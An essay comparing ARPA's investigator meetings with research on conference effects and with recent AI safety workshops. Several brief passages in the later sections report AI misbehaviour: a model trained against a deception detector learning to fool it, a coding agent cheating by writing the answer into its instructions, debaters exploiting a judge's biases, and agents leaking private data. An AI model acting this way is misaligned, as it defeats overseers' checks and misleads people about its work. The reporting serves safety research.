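Apart from the meetings, ARPA's researchers shared long contracts, rare computers, visits, moves between laboratories and, from 1969, the network. The office had also picked them for their ability. If it picked well, they would have outperformed other researchers even if they had never met, so comparing them with the rest of the field would mix the effect of the meetings with the effect of selection.

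In his Draper Prize speech, Kay called funding "people, not projects" a cornerstone of success at both ARPA and Xerox PARC, provided the people were able and self-motivated. He also credited a working rule at PARC that had nothing to do with conferences. Butler Lampson, who shared the prize, insisted that researchers build every system for 100 users and rely on it for their own daily work. Kay believed this rule made many of the most important projects usable at least a year earlier than expected. He admitted that the key principles behind ARPA and PARC had proved "elusive."

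PARC makes it harder to argue that the PI meetings mattered. A few dozen researchers there, some of whom Taylor had funded at ARPA, built a personal computer, the Ethernet network and the laser printer. They worked in the same laboratory, so they did not need an annual meeting to learn about each other's work. But they also argued with each other constantly under Taylor, who had chaired the PI meetings. PARC's success could mean that talent and money are enough, or that meeting every day is better than meeting once a year.

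Some contractors thought freedom from paperwork mattered most. Gilliam quotes a 1990 interview with Alexander McKenzie, who worked on the ARPANET at BBN. McKenzie said the company didn't have to invite bids and could just choose a Honeywell computer that would do the job. He thought bidding would have added three months to BBN's nine-month schedule.

### Traceable ideas and survivors' memories

The best evidence that meetings change anything comes from encounters where we know what someone learned, from whom, and what they did next. Roberts's change to faster lines after Gatlinburg is the most convincing example in ARPA's history, because his own paper recorded the slower speed beforehand and the timing does not depend on anyone's memory. The evidence for Clark's idea for the IMP and Kay's calculations about the flat panel is mostly what the two men said many years later.

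Participants also valued the time they spent together. McKenzie recalled long Network Working Group meetings spent "hammering out ideas," and said "something really good came out of it." In the early 1970s Jon Postel complained to him that accountants considered the travel a boondoggle. Postel pointed out that his salary came out of the same fixed contract, so he had no reason to waste money on travel. His willingness to pay for trips out of that budget is better evidence of the meetings' value than praise after the event. Willingness to travel is weaker evidence for the PI meetings, because the investigators' funder was in the room, which gave them a reason to attend whatever they learned there.

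There is also a good case that the meetings mattered little. The Ann Arbor meeting may have sped up the IMP by only about six months, and Licklider credited his choice of people for the community. Many of the conversations that participants remembered took place in cars, on tours or at other organisations' conferences. People this talented and well funded would probably have met anyway.

The surviving testimony is also a biased sample. *Transforming computer technology* (Norberg, O'Neill and Freedman, 1996), a history of the office, lists the people interviewed. People who learned nothing useful and left research are unlikely to appear on such a list. Suppose 200 people attend a series of meetings, ten become famous, and each of the ten remembers one important conversation. A historian will collect ten good stories whether the meetings caused all ten careers or none.

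Researchers studying more recent meetings have tried to avoid this problem by comparing people who met with similar people who, ideally by chance, did not.

### Who works with whom

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, describes a randomised trial at Harvard in early 2012. The university was offering $50,000 grants for new uses of medical imaging, and each application had to include at least one person who had attended an evening event. The 402 participants each came on one of three nights, and the organisers randomly assigned them to one of four rooms. In each room, about 30 to 40 people spent 90 minutes explaining their ideas to each other beside posters. Everyone later received a booklet of all the posters, so people mainly missed the chance to talk to those in other rooms, except during a 15-minute break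 that all the rooms shared.

Of about 6,700 pairs of people who shared a room, 19 (0.28 per cent) applied for a grant together. Of about 20,000 pairs who came on the same night but sat in different rooms, 33 (0.16 per cent) did. The reported increase of 75 per cent amounts to about eight extra pairs, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4 to 112 per cent. That interval may be optimistic, because the effect is significant only at the 10 per cent level in the simplest analysis, and a 95 per cent interval for such a result would normally include zero.

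The increase came mainly from pairs in the same clinical area, such as neurology, for whom sharing a room raised the chance of a joint application from 0.35 to 0.94 per cent. Having already written a paper together had about a hundred times the effect of sharing a room. Two-thirds of the applications included only one person who had attended the event. ARPA's investigators mostly knew one another before they met each year, so their meetings could probably create fewer new partnerships than a conference of students from different laboratories.

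A meeting can have a much larger effect if its purpose is to form teams. *Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) studied four Scialog meetings held between 2015 and 2018 by the Research Corporation for Science Advancement, a nonprofit funder. The 254 participants were mostly early-career scientists. They spent three days in discussion groups chosen by the organisers, then formed teams of two to four and wrote funding proposals. At each meeting, between 3.5 and 6.3 per cent of the possible pairs of participants joined the same team.

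The organisers had assigned the groups with a computer program that mixed disciplines and separated people who already knew each other. Because the assignment was not random, the authors examined 2,500 other schedules for one meeting that the program had rated about as highly. Under more than 99 per cent of these, the pairs who eventually collaborated would have spent less time together than they actually did. Among pairs who had not known each other, sharing a session of three or four people made collaboration nearly nine times as likely.

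This is good evidence that seating affects who teams up, but the participants had to choose partners before they went home, and the people they had just talked to were obvious choices. The study did not follow the teams in later years. It also found no sign that pairs who had spent more time together were more likely to win funding.

In *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, Zajdela and Landry (2026) compared 52 teams of three from the same meetings with almost 114,000 other possible trios. Half an hour of conversation among all three people, with nobody else in the group, was associated with 22 times the odds of forming a team. The same amount of contact between only two of them was associated with 2.4 times the odds. Even the larger increase leaves the chance small, since their model gives three people with no contact about a one in 20,000 chance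 of forming a team, and 22 times that is about one in 900. They also say their results are not causal evidence. An organiser who hopes for teams of three could still try putting three people in a small group together before relying on separate introductions.

ARPA's PI meetings may have had more in common with the Gordon Research Conferences, a prestigious series in the natural sciences. In *Temporary colocation and collaborative discovery*, Chai and Freeman (2019) studied more than 1,200 people who attended 15 of the conferences, according to ESSEC Knowledge's *Make the Most of Your Time (and Money)*, an article from Chai's business school. They compared attendees with similar scientists who had not attended, and inferred that the conferences encouraged collaboration. Matching can account for past publications and other recorded facts, but not fully for the possibility that some people went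 because they already planned to work with others there. This makes the design weaker than Harvard's random assignment of people to rooms.

### More research, or different partners

A funder presumably wants new partnerships only as a means to better research. In August 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it began, because of Hurricane Isaac. *Lost in the Storm*, by Campos, Leon and McQuillin, used the published programme to identify the people who would have met, and compared them with participants in the three previous years. To allow for other changes in the field, it also followed participants in a similar conference in the Midwest that went ahead every year. The data covered 17,467 academics.

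The cancellation reduced a participant's chance of later writing a paper with someone else on the programme by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16 per cent. By a simpler calculation, there were 76 fewer collaborations than expected (548 rather than 624, according to Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm*). The loss was clearest among people from different institutions. People due to speak in the same session showed no particular effect, which suggests much of the benefit of a large conference comes from outside the scheduled talks.

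However, the authors found no detectable fall in the total number of papers that participants published or in their number of new co-authors. Many participants had apparently found other partners. The conference might still have led to more papers, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of about a twentieth of a paper per person, or about 200 papers across the 4,203 people on the programme.

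Pairs from the cancelled meeting who did publish together appeared in journals that ranked, on average, five places lower on a list of 149. Campos and colleagues think conferences help people find better-suited partners. This is plausible, but the cancellation also changed which pairs published at all, so the two sets of papers may differ in other ways. The association had also cancelled its job interviews, and some of the co-authors on the programme might not have travelled to New Orleans anyway. A conference of thousands is also a poor guide to what happens when twenty people meet at a ski lodge.

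The Harvard trial involved a smaller event but a longer follow-up. Reviewers had given applications from same-room pairs about the same scores as the others. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) tracked the participants' publications from 2013 to 2018. Electronic badges at the event had recorded who stood face to face for at least a minute, but about a quarter failed, which left 306 scientists and 15,817 pairs. On average, sharing a room made almost no difference to how many papers two people wrote together over the six years.

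The paper highlights an increase of 1.2 joint papers among pairs who talked and whose fields partly overlapped, with a 95 per cent interval from slightly below zero to about 2.6. But only about 300 pairs, 1.9 per cent of the total, had partly overlapping fields, and most of these had been in different rooms. Pairs in the same field who talked wrote about one fewer paper together, and cited each other about three fewer times, than similar pairs who did not talk. The paper suggests that meeting made them more aware that they were competitors.

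This is strange because people in the same clinical area had been the most likely to apply for grants together after sharing a room. Lane and colleagues argue that a common background helps people start a project quickly but matters less over time. Luck could also explain part of the result, since testing several outcomes on several kinds of pairs will probably turn up a few large effects by chance. A funder who checked after a month would have concluded that the event brought researchers in the same field together, but after six years might have concluded that it drove them apart.

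### Whether results spread

People can use each other's results without working together, and whether they do may be the more relevant test for a meeting made up mostly of project reports. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, Leon and McQuillin also used the cancellation of the political science conference to estimate that presenting a paper at the conference brings it 15 to 17 more downloads within two years and raises its chance of being cited by five percentage points. So a conference can bring work more readers even if it does not increase the amount of work produced.

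At Harvard, Lane and colleagues looked at whether scientists who talked in pairs began to publish on subjects that had previously appeared only in their partner's papers. They identified subjects by the standard keywords that librarians attach to medical articles. Among pairs with a moderate overlap in interests, talking led to about six new keywords per scientist, roughly as many as one article carries. They found no clear effect for pairs with very similar or very different interests. These results fit the problem ARPA faced as its programmes widened to include both AI and climate research.

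*The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* examined an arrangement closer to a PI meeting, in which scientists served together on panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. Using differences in when people served, the study found that pairs cited each other more after meeting. The effect lasted up to ten years and grew with the number of times they had met. This supports holding a meeting every year with many of the same people, despite the risk of a closed circle. But researchers sometimes cite a colleague out of courtesy, so more citations do not always mean that anyone has learned more.

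### Why one meeting cannot show its own effect

The organiser of a small meeting might hope to count collaborations afterwards to see whether the number has risen. Suppose twenty investigators attend, making 190 pairs, and each pair would have a 2 per cent chance of starting a project together within a few years without the meeting. The expected number of collaborations is then 190 × 0.02, or 3.8. If the meeting raises the chance to 3 per cent, the expected number is 5.7, an increase of 1.9.

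But the number would vary by about this much by chance anyway. If the pairs are independent, the standard deviation, which measures the typical variation due to chance, is the square root of 190 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 1.9. A group that never met would produce six or more collaborations about 18 per cent of the time. A group whose meeting raised each pair's chance of collaborating by half would still produce four or fewer about a third of the time. An organiser therefore has no good reason to celebrate a count of six or to cancel next year's meeting over a count of three.

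The 2 per cent is only an illustration. Real chances depend on what counts as a collaboration and how much the organisers encourage it:

| Chance for each pair without the extra effect | Expected among 190 pairs | Added by a 50 per cent rise | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 per cent, as for pairs in different rooms in the trial by Boudreau and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 2 per cent, the illustration | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
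| 6.3 per cent, the highest share among the meetings that Zajdela and colleagues studied | 12.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

Even in the last row, the added collaborations amount to less than two standard deviations. The true variation is also larger than the table shows, because real pairs are not independent. One sociable, well-funded investigator may start three projects at once.

An evaluator who wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 3 per cent, at the usual standard of statistical significance, would need about 3,800 pairs who had met and 3,800 similar pairs who had not. Getting them would take about twenty meetings, each with twenty new people, and twenty comparable groups that did not meet. A single meeting of 88 people would also contain about 3,800 pairs, but most of them would hardly speak to each other. ARPA's annual meetings could not have supplied enough data, even with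 perfect records, because many of the same people came back each year.

### What to record

An organiser can still collect information that will be useful after several meetings. The most valuable is a list of everyone who applied, including those who were turned down or declined a place. If forty qualified people want twenty places, the organiser can draw lots and track what all forty do afterwards. The twenty who lose the draw show roughly what the others would have done without the meeting. If the organiser prefers to choose, the people who only just missed a place are a better comparison than the field as a whole, though they may still be slightly weaker or less well connected than those chosen.

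Organisers need to record prior ties before anyone arrives, because people may later forget how well they knew each other. The Scialog organisers asked participants to rate their knowledge of every other participant on a four-point scale. With twenty people, this takes each person only a few minutes. Organisers should also note who has already published together and who shares an employer or a former supervisor. Otherwise the meeting will get credit for partnerships already under way.

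If a lottery for places at the meeting is unacceptable, the organiser can assign seats at random. With 20 participants at five tables of four, 30 of the 190 possible pairs sit together, and comparing them with the other 160 shows whether sitting together matters. Ten such meetings would give 300 seated pairs, too few to detect a 50 per cent rise from a low starting point but enough to detect an effect as large as the one at Scialog. This method measures only the effect of sharing a table, not of attending the meeting.

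Participants could also write half a page before the meeting about their plans for the coming year and what they consider their hardest problem. A week afterwards, they could write down anything they intend to change and who persuaded them. A year later, the organiser can check whether they did it. A dated plan that changes soon after a conversation is much better evidence than a story someone tells at an award ceremony. The notes should include projects that people decide to drop, because saving a colleague from two wasted years may be one of the best results of a critical discussion, and a count of joint papers won't include it.

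Follow-up has to continue for several years. Grant applications may appear within weeks, but Campos and colleagues waited two to three years before counting published papers, because earlier ones were probably well advanced by the time of the conference. Organisers could check after one, three and six years, and should decide in advance which outcomes matter most, so that they don't end up emphasising a lucky result in one small group. They should record each person's total output as well as work with other participants, because a new collaborator may only replace an old one. For recruitment, they should record who changed jobs and how they first heard of the post. For shared identity, they could ask participants, before the meeting and a year later, to name the five people they would go to for help with a technical problem.

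A record of what a meeting changed should also include the money and time it took. Besides travel and accommodation, a three-day meeting of twenty people takes sixty working days that they could have spent on research. Boudreau and colleagues declined to say whether their event had made science more productive overall, partly because of the time it took. A funder could compare the meeting with spending the same money and days on visits between laboratories, where the host can show a guest the actual machine.

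## AI safety workshops for established researchers

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them or the systems act in ways their developers did not intend. Much of this work is alignment research, the attempt to build AI that does what people want and stays under human control.

Senior AI safety researchers meet several times a year, but no single office funds them all, so nobody can call them together the way ARPA called its investigators. The nearest equivalent of a PI meeting took place in January 2017, when researchers with grants from the same programme met for two days at Asilomar, California. The programme had grown out of a conference in Puerto Rico two years earlier.

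### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), then a new nonprofit, held the conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped pay for it, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England, helped organise it. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names 79 people in its group photograph, including AI researchers, the founders of DeepMind, economists, lawyers, philosophers and Elon Musk.

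AI safety had no peer-reviewed grants programme yet, so few people had a funded project to report on. A typical session had a few 20-minute talks and a panel discussion. On both full days, participants also had more than two hours for small-group discussions on the beach. FLI kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission.

CSER's director, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that the conference led to a set of research priorities and that many AI leaders signed an open letter calling for robust and beneficial AI. Ten days after the conference ended, CSER (2015) announced that Musk had given $10 million for research. Musk was already an adviser to CSER, so he had been interested in the subject before he went to San Juan. The conference may have persuaded him to give, or it may only have been a good occasion to do so.

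FLI then invited proposals. Tegmark's *And the winners are…* (2015) reported that July that FLI had received almost 300 and chosen 37. The foundation Open Philanthropy, whose programme officer Howie Lempel had been in San Juan, added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the final total as $6.5 million.

About a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy reviewed what its contribution had achieved. FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, including some workshops that grantees had only taken part in. Open Philanthropy thought the programme had probably made safety research more respectable, but was unsure by how much. It had also become more worried about researchers who describe work they would have done anyway as AI safety. An organiser who invites people because they hold safety grants will therefore get some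 who have little interest in safety.

The review also contains the best evidence that the conference affected another funder. Open Philanthropy understood that an official at the US National Science Foundation had contacted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for including language like FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. This account is second-hand, but it names the people involved and describes how the letter could plausibly have influenced the call.

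### The grantees at Asilomar

The 2017 workshop ran on 4 and 5 January, just before a larger conference for which FLI listed more than 150 people. According to the programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), 25 grant winners gave talks. The sponsors included Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, so the grantees were reporting at an event their funders had helped pay for, much as ARPA's investigators did.

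FLI grouped the talks by subject and followed three of the groups with a panel on future directions. This probably made it easier for listeners to find the weak points in each other's work than at ARPA's later, more varied meetings. But the talks were short. On the second morning, seven grantees spoke and then sat on one of these panels, and a second panel followed, all within three hours. If the two panels took an hour in total, each grantee had about 17 minutes for a talk.

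The second panel was a "red team," a group that looks for flaws in a plan. Its five members discussed what could go wrong with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic. Judging by its title, the panel questioned the field's general prospects rather than any one grantee's results. Taylor had made each investigator defend a particular project, which is more uncomfortable for the investigator and probably more useful.

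Of the 25 grantees who spoke, 11 also appear in the Puerto Rico photograph. They had won their grants in an open competition, and few people worked on AI safety in 2015, so some overlap was inevitable. But people who discuss a new field's priorities have a head start when someone funds them. An organiser can reduce it by publishing the priorities well before the deadline, with enough explanation for someone who missed the meeting.

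The larger conference tried to get its participants to agree on principles for AI. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains the method. FLI drafted a list from existing reports and revised it after surveying the participants before they arrived. Small groups at the conference then proposed changes, including competing versions of some principles. FLI kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported in a final survey.

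This is an efficient way to find what a large group will accept, but people can accept the same sentence for different reasons. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, supported a principle against assuming upper limits on future AI, but said it bothered him because it seemed to imply an immediate danger from superhuman AI, and he was much more worried about lost jobs. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* reports that Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, said the exercise was harder because the field had "no cohesive identity."

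FLI announced a second grants competition in December 2017 (Kumar, 2018, *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter*). The California State Assembly also analysed a resolution about the principles. FLI calls them one of the most influential sets of principles for governing AI. That may well be true, but a legislature can endorse principles without any laboratory changing what it does.

### The meetings of 2025 and 2026

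Three series of meetings now bring established researchers together. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, runs the Alignment Workshops, which are mostly talks and conversations. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) gather prominent scientists from China and the West to write joint statements. Singapore's government holds a conference to agree on research priorities.

| Meeting | Attendance | Length | Main public result |
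|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Workshop, Singapore, April 2025 | Over 150 | 1 day | Over 40 presentations |
| Singapore conference, April 2025 | Over 100 | 1 day | List of research priorities |
| IDAIS, Shanghai, July 2025 | No figure found | Not known | Signed statement |
| Alignment Workshop, San Diego, December 2025 | Over 300 | 2 days | More than 30 recorded talks |
| Alignment Workshop, London, March 2026 | Over 200 | 2 days | 34 talks, many of them recorded |
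| Singapore conference, May 2026 | Over 100 contributors to its report | 2 days | Revised priorities and a report on AI agents |
| IDAIS, London, 2026 | No figure found | 3 days | Signed statement |
| Alignment Workshop, Seoul, July 2026 | Nearly 200 | 1 day | Recorded talks |

The Alignment Workshop figures come from FAR.AI, chiefly from *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (FAR.AI Staff, 2025), *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) and *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). FAR.AI published the London and Seoul reports within about three weeks of the events. They summarise the talks well, but were written too soon to know whether anyone changed their research. FAR.AI's *Events* page quotes a professor who called the workshop the most productive academic event he had attended per unit of time. Organisers choose which compliments to publish, so the quote shows only that some busy people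 thought the workshop worth attending.

The two Singapore conferences produced more definite results. The organisers of the 2025 meeting called its list of priorities a "living document" (Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025)), and they revised it a year later. The original had three parts: assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) adds a fourth, preparing society for failures and misuse, on the grounds that the past year's incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Researchers can compare the two versions to see what the group changed its mind about, which they cannot do with ARPA's PI meetings.

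The IDAIS statements have also moved from general to more specific warnings. In Shanghai, the scientists called on governments and researchers to keep advanced AI aligned and under human control (Gu, 2025, *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*). In London, they warned that people with little technical skill would get access to some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year (Tsinghua University, 2026, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*). That prediction is specific enough to check, and doing so would be worth an hour at the next dialogue.

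### Who pays, and what they can ask for

FAR.AI itself depends largely on grants. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters, including Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and a fund supported by the AI companies' industry body. FAR.AI does not control the budgets of most people who attend its workshops, so they can admit that a project has failed without worrying that the host will cancel it. ARPA's investigators could not do this in front of Taylor or Roberts.

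The drawback is that the host has much less power than ARPA had to act on what it hears. Roberts could stop funding compilers if he decided they were no longer worth it. If everyone in Seoul had agreed that some line of safety research was hopeless, FAR.AI could have changed its own research and published a summary. Casper and Mindermann hope the Singapore priorities will inform research funding, but each funder has to decide whether to follow them.

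No funder dominates AI safety the way ARPA dominated computing. In 2025, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. ARIA, a British government agency, had announced a £59 million safety programme. A researcher who annoys one funder can therefore apply to another, but the choice is narrower than a list of names suggests, because Open Philanthropy helped pay for the 2015 grants and the Asilomar meeting and, under its new name, supports FAR.AI. People who think Open Philanthropy has neglected something important may still hesitate to say so.

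The best candidate for a new PI meeting is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it has over £27 million for some 60 projects. That averages about £450,000 each. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that it also offers grantees access to computers and advice from AISI's scientists. This support resembles what ARPA offered its contractors. It is unclear whether AISI also plans to bring the grantees together regularly.

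AISI could give each of sixty project leaders an hour by dividing them by subject, as FLI did, into six groups of ten. Each group would need ten hours, or about a day and a half, and everyone could meet on the second afternoon to hear what the groups had disagreed about.

AISI would also have to decide whether to let its partners listen. According to UK AISI, the project's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. A grantee who finds a weakness in one company's model might have to describe it in front of both that company, which helps pay for the research, and its competitors. The company needs to know about the weakness but could hear of it privately beforehand. The meeting could then discuss the method without giving rivals or anyone else instructions for exploiting the model.

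### Who gets in

ARPA invited the people it funded, whereas FAR.AI selects from people who apply. Lim (2026) writes in *My First AI Safety Workshop* that the application form for the London workshop covered applicants' experience, the questions they wanted answered and whom they hoped to meet. Lim, a physicist by training who had recently moved into AI safety, was on a research fellowship in Cambridge. Only about 15 per cent of the fellows who applied were invited.

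The form is a good idea whatever the acceptance rate. A person who can name a question and three people who might answer it is likely to use the two days well, and the organiser can introduce them to each other. But when organisers select by judgement, applicants who share their view of what matters will tend to look more promising, a drawback ARPA's rule did not have. FAR.AI's programme committees offer some protection against this because they include people from other organisations. *San Diego Alignment Workshop* lists committee members from OpenAI, Anthropic, Carnegie Mellon University and the Collective Intelligence Project.

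FAR.AI often holds its workshops alongside large AI conferences. It has held them in San Diego just before NeurIPS, in Singapore the day before ICLR and in Seoul during ICML. Licklider had likewise held meetings alongside those of computer societies. Researchers already travelling to the conference need only an extra day or two, which saves money and makes it easier for people outside AI safety to come. But some will be preoccupied with the paper they have to present the next day.

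The three series invite people separately, but their participants partly overlap. The four scientists who started IDAIS, Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, all sat on the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore conference. At least five people who worked on that conference's report in May also spoke in Seoul in July. Having a regular core helps people resume earlier arguments, but it also makes agreement among the three meetings weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be.

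Most people who attend an Alignment Workshop do not give a talk. The London workshop had 34 talks and more than 200 participants, so at most about one in six spoke. FAR.AI relies on private conversations to involve the rest, and it encouraged everyone to arrange them through an app that listed the participants. Lim had three or four a day. If each of 200 people had seven conversations over two days, at most 700 of the 19,900 possible pairs would talk. Even an energetic participant therefore meets only a small part of the group, so it matters a great deal who suggests the meetings.

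### Criticism in public and in private

Speakers at the London workshop disagreed about research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. Christopher Summerfield, of Oxford and AISI, criticised this research, comparing it with the ape language research of the 1970s and arguing that its methods might be circular. Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation Apollo Research studies scheming, proposed ways to predict it. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, a member of the programme committee, presented a test for detecting it. Inviting someone to criticise a subject that one of the organisers works on is a good sign, although FAR.AI's report does not record whether anyone answered him.

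Two of the shorter talks reached seemingly conflicting conclusions about debate, a method in which AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge. Konstantinos Voudouris of AISI found that debate can backfire when the debaters exploit the judge's biases. Rory Greig of Google DeepMind found that it can make a judge harder to manipulate. Both could be right, since they may have used different judges or tasks. With ten minutes each, speakers can do little more than announce their results. An organiser could instead give two such speakers an hour together and ask them to agree on an experiment that would show when debate helps.

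Detailed criticism seems to happen mostly in private. Two people in London independently sent Lim to the same researcher, who commented on Lim's project as if he were reviewing a paper. Lim found this more useful than the talks. Private criticism is also kinder than harsh criticism in front of 200 people. But nobody else heard the researcher's comments, so someone else in London with the same problem would have had to find the same reviewer. At ARPA's meetings, according to Taylor, twenty investigators could listen to the criticism of one project and apply it to their own.

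FAR.AI made the London workshop off the record unless a speaker chose otherwise, to encourage frankness. According to *London Alignment Workshop*, journalists wearing badges could attend and walk around freely, but they needed permission to report conversations. FLI had kept the press out of its Puerto Rico meeting. FAR.AI's approach may lead to better-informed reporting, but some participants will still be more careful when they see a press badge.

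### What companies keep to themselves

Many of the field's leading researchers work for companies that compete with each other. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the 2026 Singapore report as individuals. ARPA's contractors also competed, but mostly for money from the same office, which wanted them to share their results. Gleave (2025), who runs FAR.AI, notes in *AI in 2025* that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that developers now rely more and more on trade secrets.

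Company researchers share useful lessons. In San Diego, Samuel Bowman of Anthropic spoke about what the company had learned from its first safety case on misalignment, a structured argument that a system's own aims will not cause serious harm. In Seoul, Noam Brown of OpenAI explained why a new model, GPT-5.5, had scored only slightly higher than its predecessor on a test of hacking ability, at 82 per cent against 79. The older model had used more thinking time. When Brown compared them over the same thinking time, the gap was much larger, so a test that allows little thinking time could make a dangerous model look harmless. Rival companies can use this lesson without learning how OpenAI trained either model.

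Evidence that is important for safety is harder to share when it is also commercially valuable. Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI told the Seoul workshop that nobody outside the AI companies knew how far they had automated their own AI research. If AI speeds up that research, safety work and regulation will have less time to catch up. Chan asked the researchers there to develop ways of measuring whether safety work was keeping pace. The best data would probably come from inside the companies, but publishing it might show rivals how to speed up their own research.

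A workshop can do little to help companies share confidential information. An off-the-record rule protects a speaker from journalists, but competitors in the room still hear what is said. Employees may also lack the authority to reveal the information, even if they trust the audience. A company could show more to an outside evaluator who agreed to keep some of it confidential, but other researchers would then have to rely on the evaluator's summary.

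Casper and Mindermann accept this limit, describing research on managing AI's risks as often a shared interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property." One subject that companies were willing to discuss at the 2026 conference was how to run AI agents safely. Developers contributed their current practices, which became ten principles in the report, including giving an agent only the access it needs for its task and making sure people can interrupt it. Companies have a reason to share such practices, because customers who read about one company's runaway agent may stop trusting other companies' agents too. An organiser who wants rivals to talk could start with problems like this, where one company's failure harms the others.

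### What still needs a room

Researchers no longer need to meet to learn about each other's finished work. In March, Stefan Heimersheim of Google DeepMind told the London workshop about a study which found that a model trained against a deception detector sometimes learns to fool the detector instead of becoming honest. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI presented the same study in Seoul in July, after it had won an honourable mention at ICML. Anyone who missed both talks could still read the paper. In the 1960s, Roberts had found reading papers a very slow way to learn about other researchers' work.

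Researchers can prepare much of a joint statement without meeting in person. FLI did much of the work on the Asilomar principles through surveys before anyone arrived, and Bengio took part in the Shanghai dialogue remotely and still signed its statement. The scientists at IDAIS-London drafted and signed theirs over three days together, and disputed sentences are easier to settle in person than by email. An organiser can circulate a draft early and use the meeting to settle the sentences that people refuse to sign.

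A better reason to meet is that people from different countries or rival companies may have no other regular contact. Myuhng-Joo Kim, of South Korea's AI safety institute, told the Seoul workshop about a six-month joint study with Singapore that tested whether AI agents leak private data. The two countries ran separate tests in twelve scenarios, and both found that an agent could complete its task perfectly while leaking sensitive information. Kim concluded that countries with different laws can cooperate if they have shared methods, comparable evidence and channels they trust. Kim did not attribute the study to any conference, but officials who have met are probably quicker to call each other when a joint test gives a strange result.

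Researchers also need a private setting to discuss unfinished and unsuccessful work. They rarely write papers about projects that failed after months of work, and they are unlikely to describe them in a recorded talk. Some will discuss smaller failures in public. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT told the Seoul audience that he had asked a coding agent to improve the instructions for a planning program, and the agent had cheated by writing the answer into the instructions. He added that he and the rest of the field had been slow to take this kind of cheating seriously. A company employee would find it much harder to say the same about an unreleased product.

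People also still find collaborators by accident. During a coffee break in London, a researcher Lim had not planned to meet showed Lim a paper in progress and suggested working together after the fellowship. Neither would have known to look for the other online, though the collaboration was still only a possibility when Lim wrote about it.

An organiser could make more time for all this by putting most of the talks online a week early. At ten minutes each, London's 34 talks would take 5 hours and 40 minutes, enough for five one-hour discussions of work in progress. Some participants would not watch the recordings, and newcomers would miss hearing many short talks in a row, which Lim found was a quick way to learn the field's vocabulary. The organiser could keep a few introductory talks for them and run the discussions at the same time in another room.

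## AI safety retreats and programmes for students and newcomers

The students ARPA invited to Allerton House already had funding, supervisors and thesis topics, so nobody had to persuade them to enter the field. Most AI safety programmes for students and newcomers try to recruit people who are curious about the subject, or established in another one, and help them become researchers or take other jobs in AI safety. A funder judging such a programme has to estimate what the participants would otherwise have done with their careers, which is harder than estimating whom they would have met.

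### From funded fellows to curious undergraduates

The Future of Life Institute's PhD fellows are the closest equivalent of ARPA's students. According to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, they receive five years of tuition, a stipend of $40,000 a year at American, British and Canadian universities, and $10,000 for expenses such as travel and computing. In 2022 the institute had 25 academics choose the first eight doctoral fellows and one postdoctoral fellow from almost 100 applications. *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*, an announcement by people in the fellowship, describes annual workshops as part of an effort to "nurture a cohort."

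FLI lists 15 doctoral fellows from the first four years. Six of them are at Berkeley and could easily meet without a workshop. Three from the first year, at MIT, ETH Zurich and Cambridge, worked together on a paper about the limits of training AI with human feedback. The fellowship may have introduced them, but their interests were so similar that they could also have found each other online. FLI is not accepting applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme.

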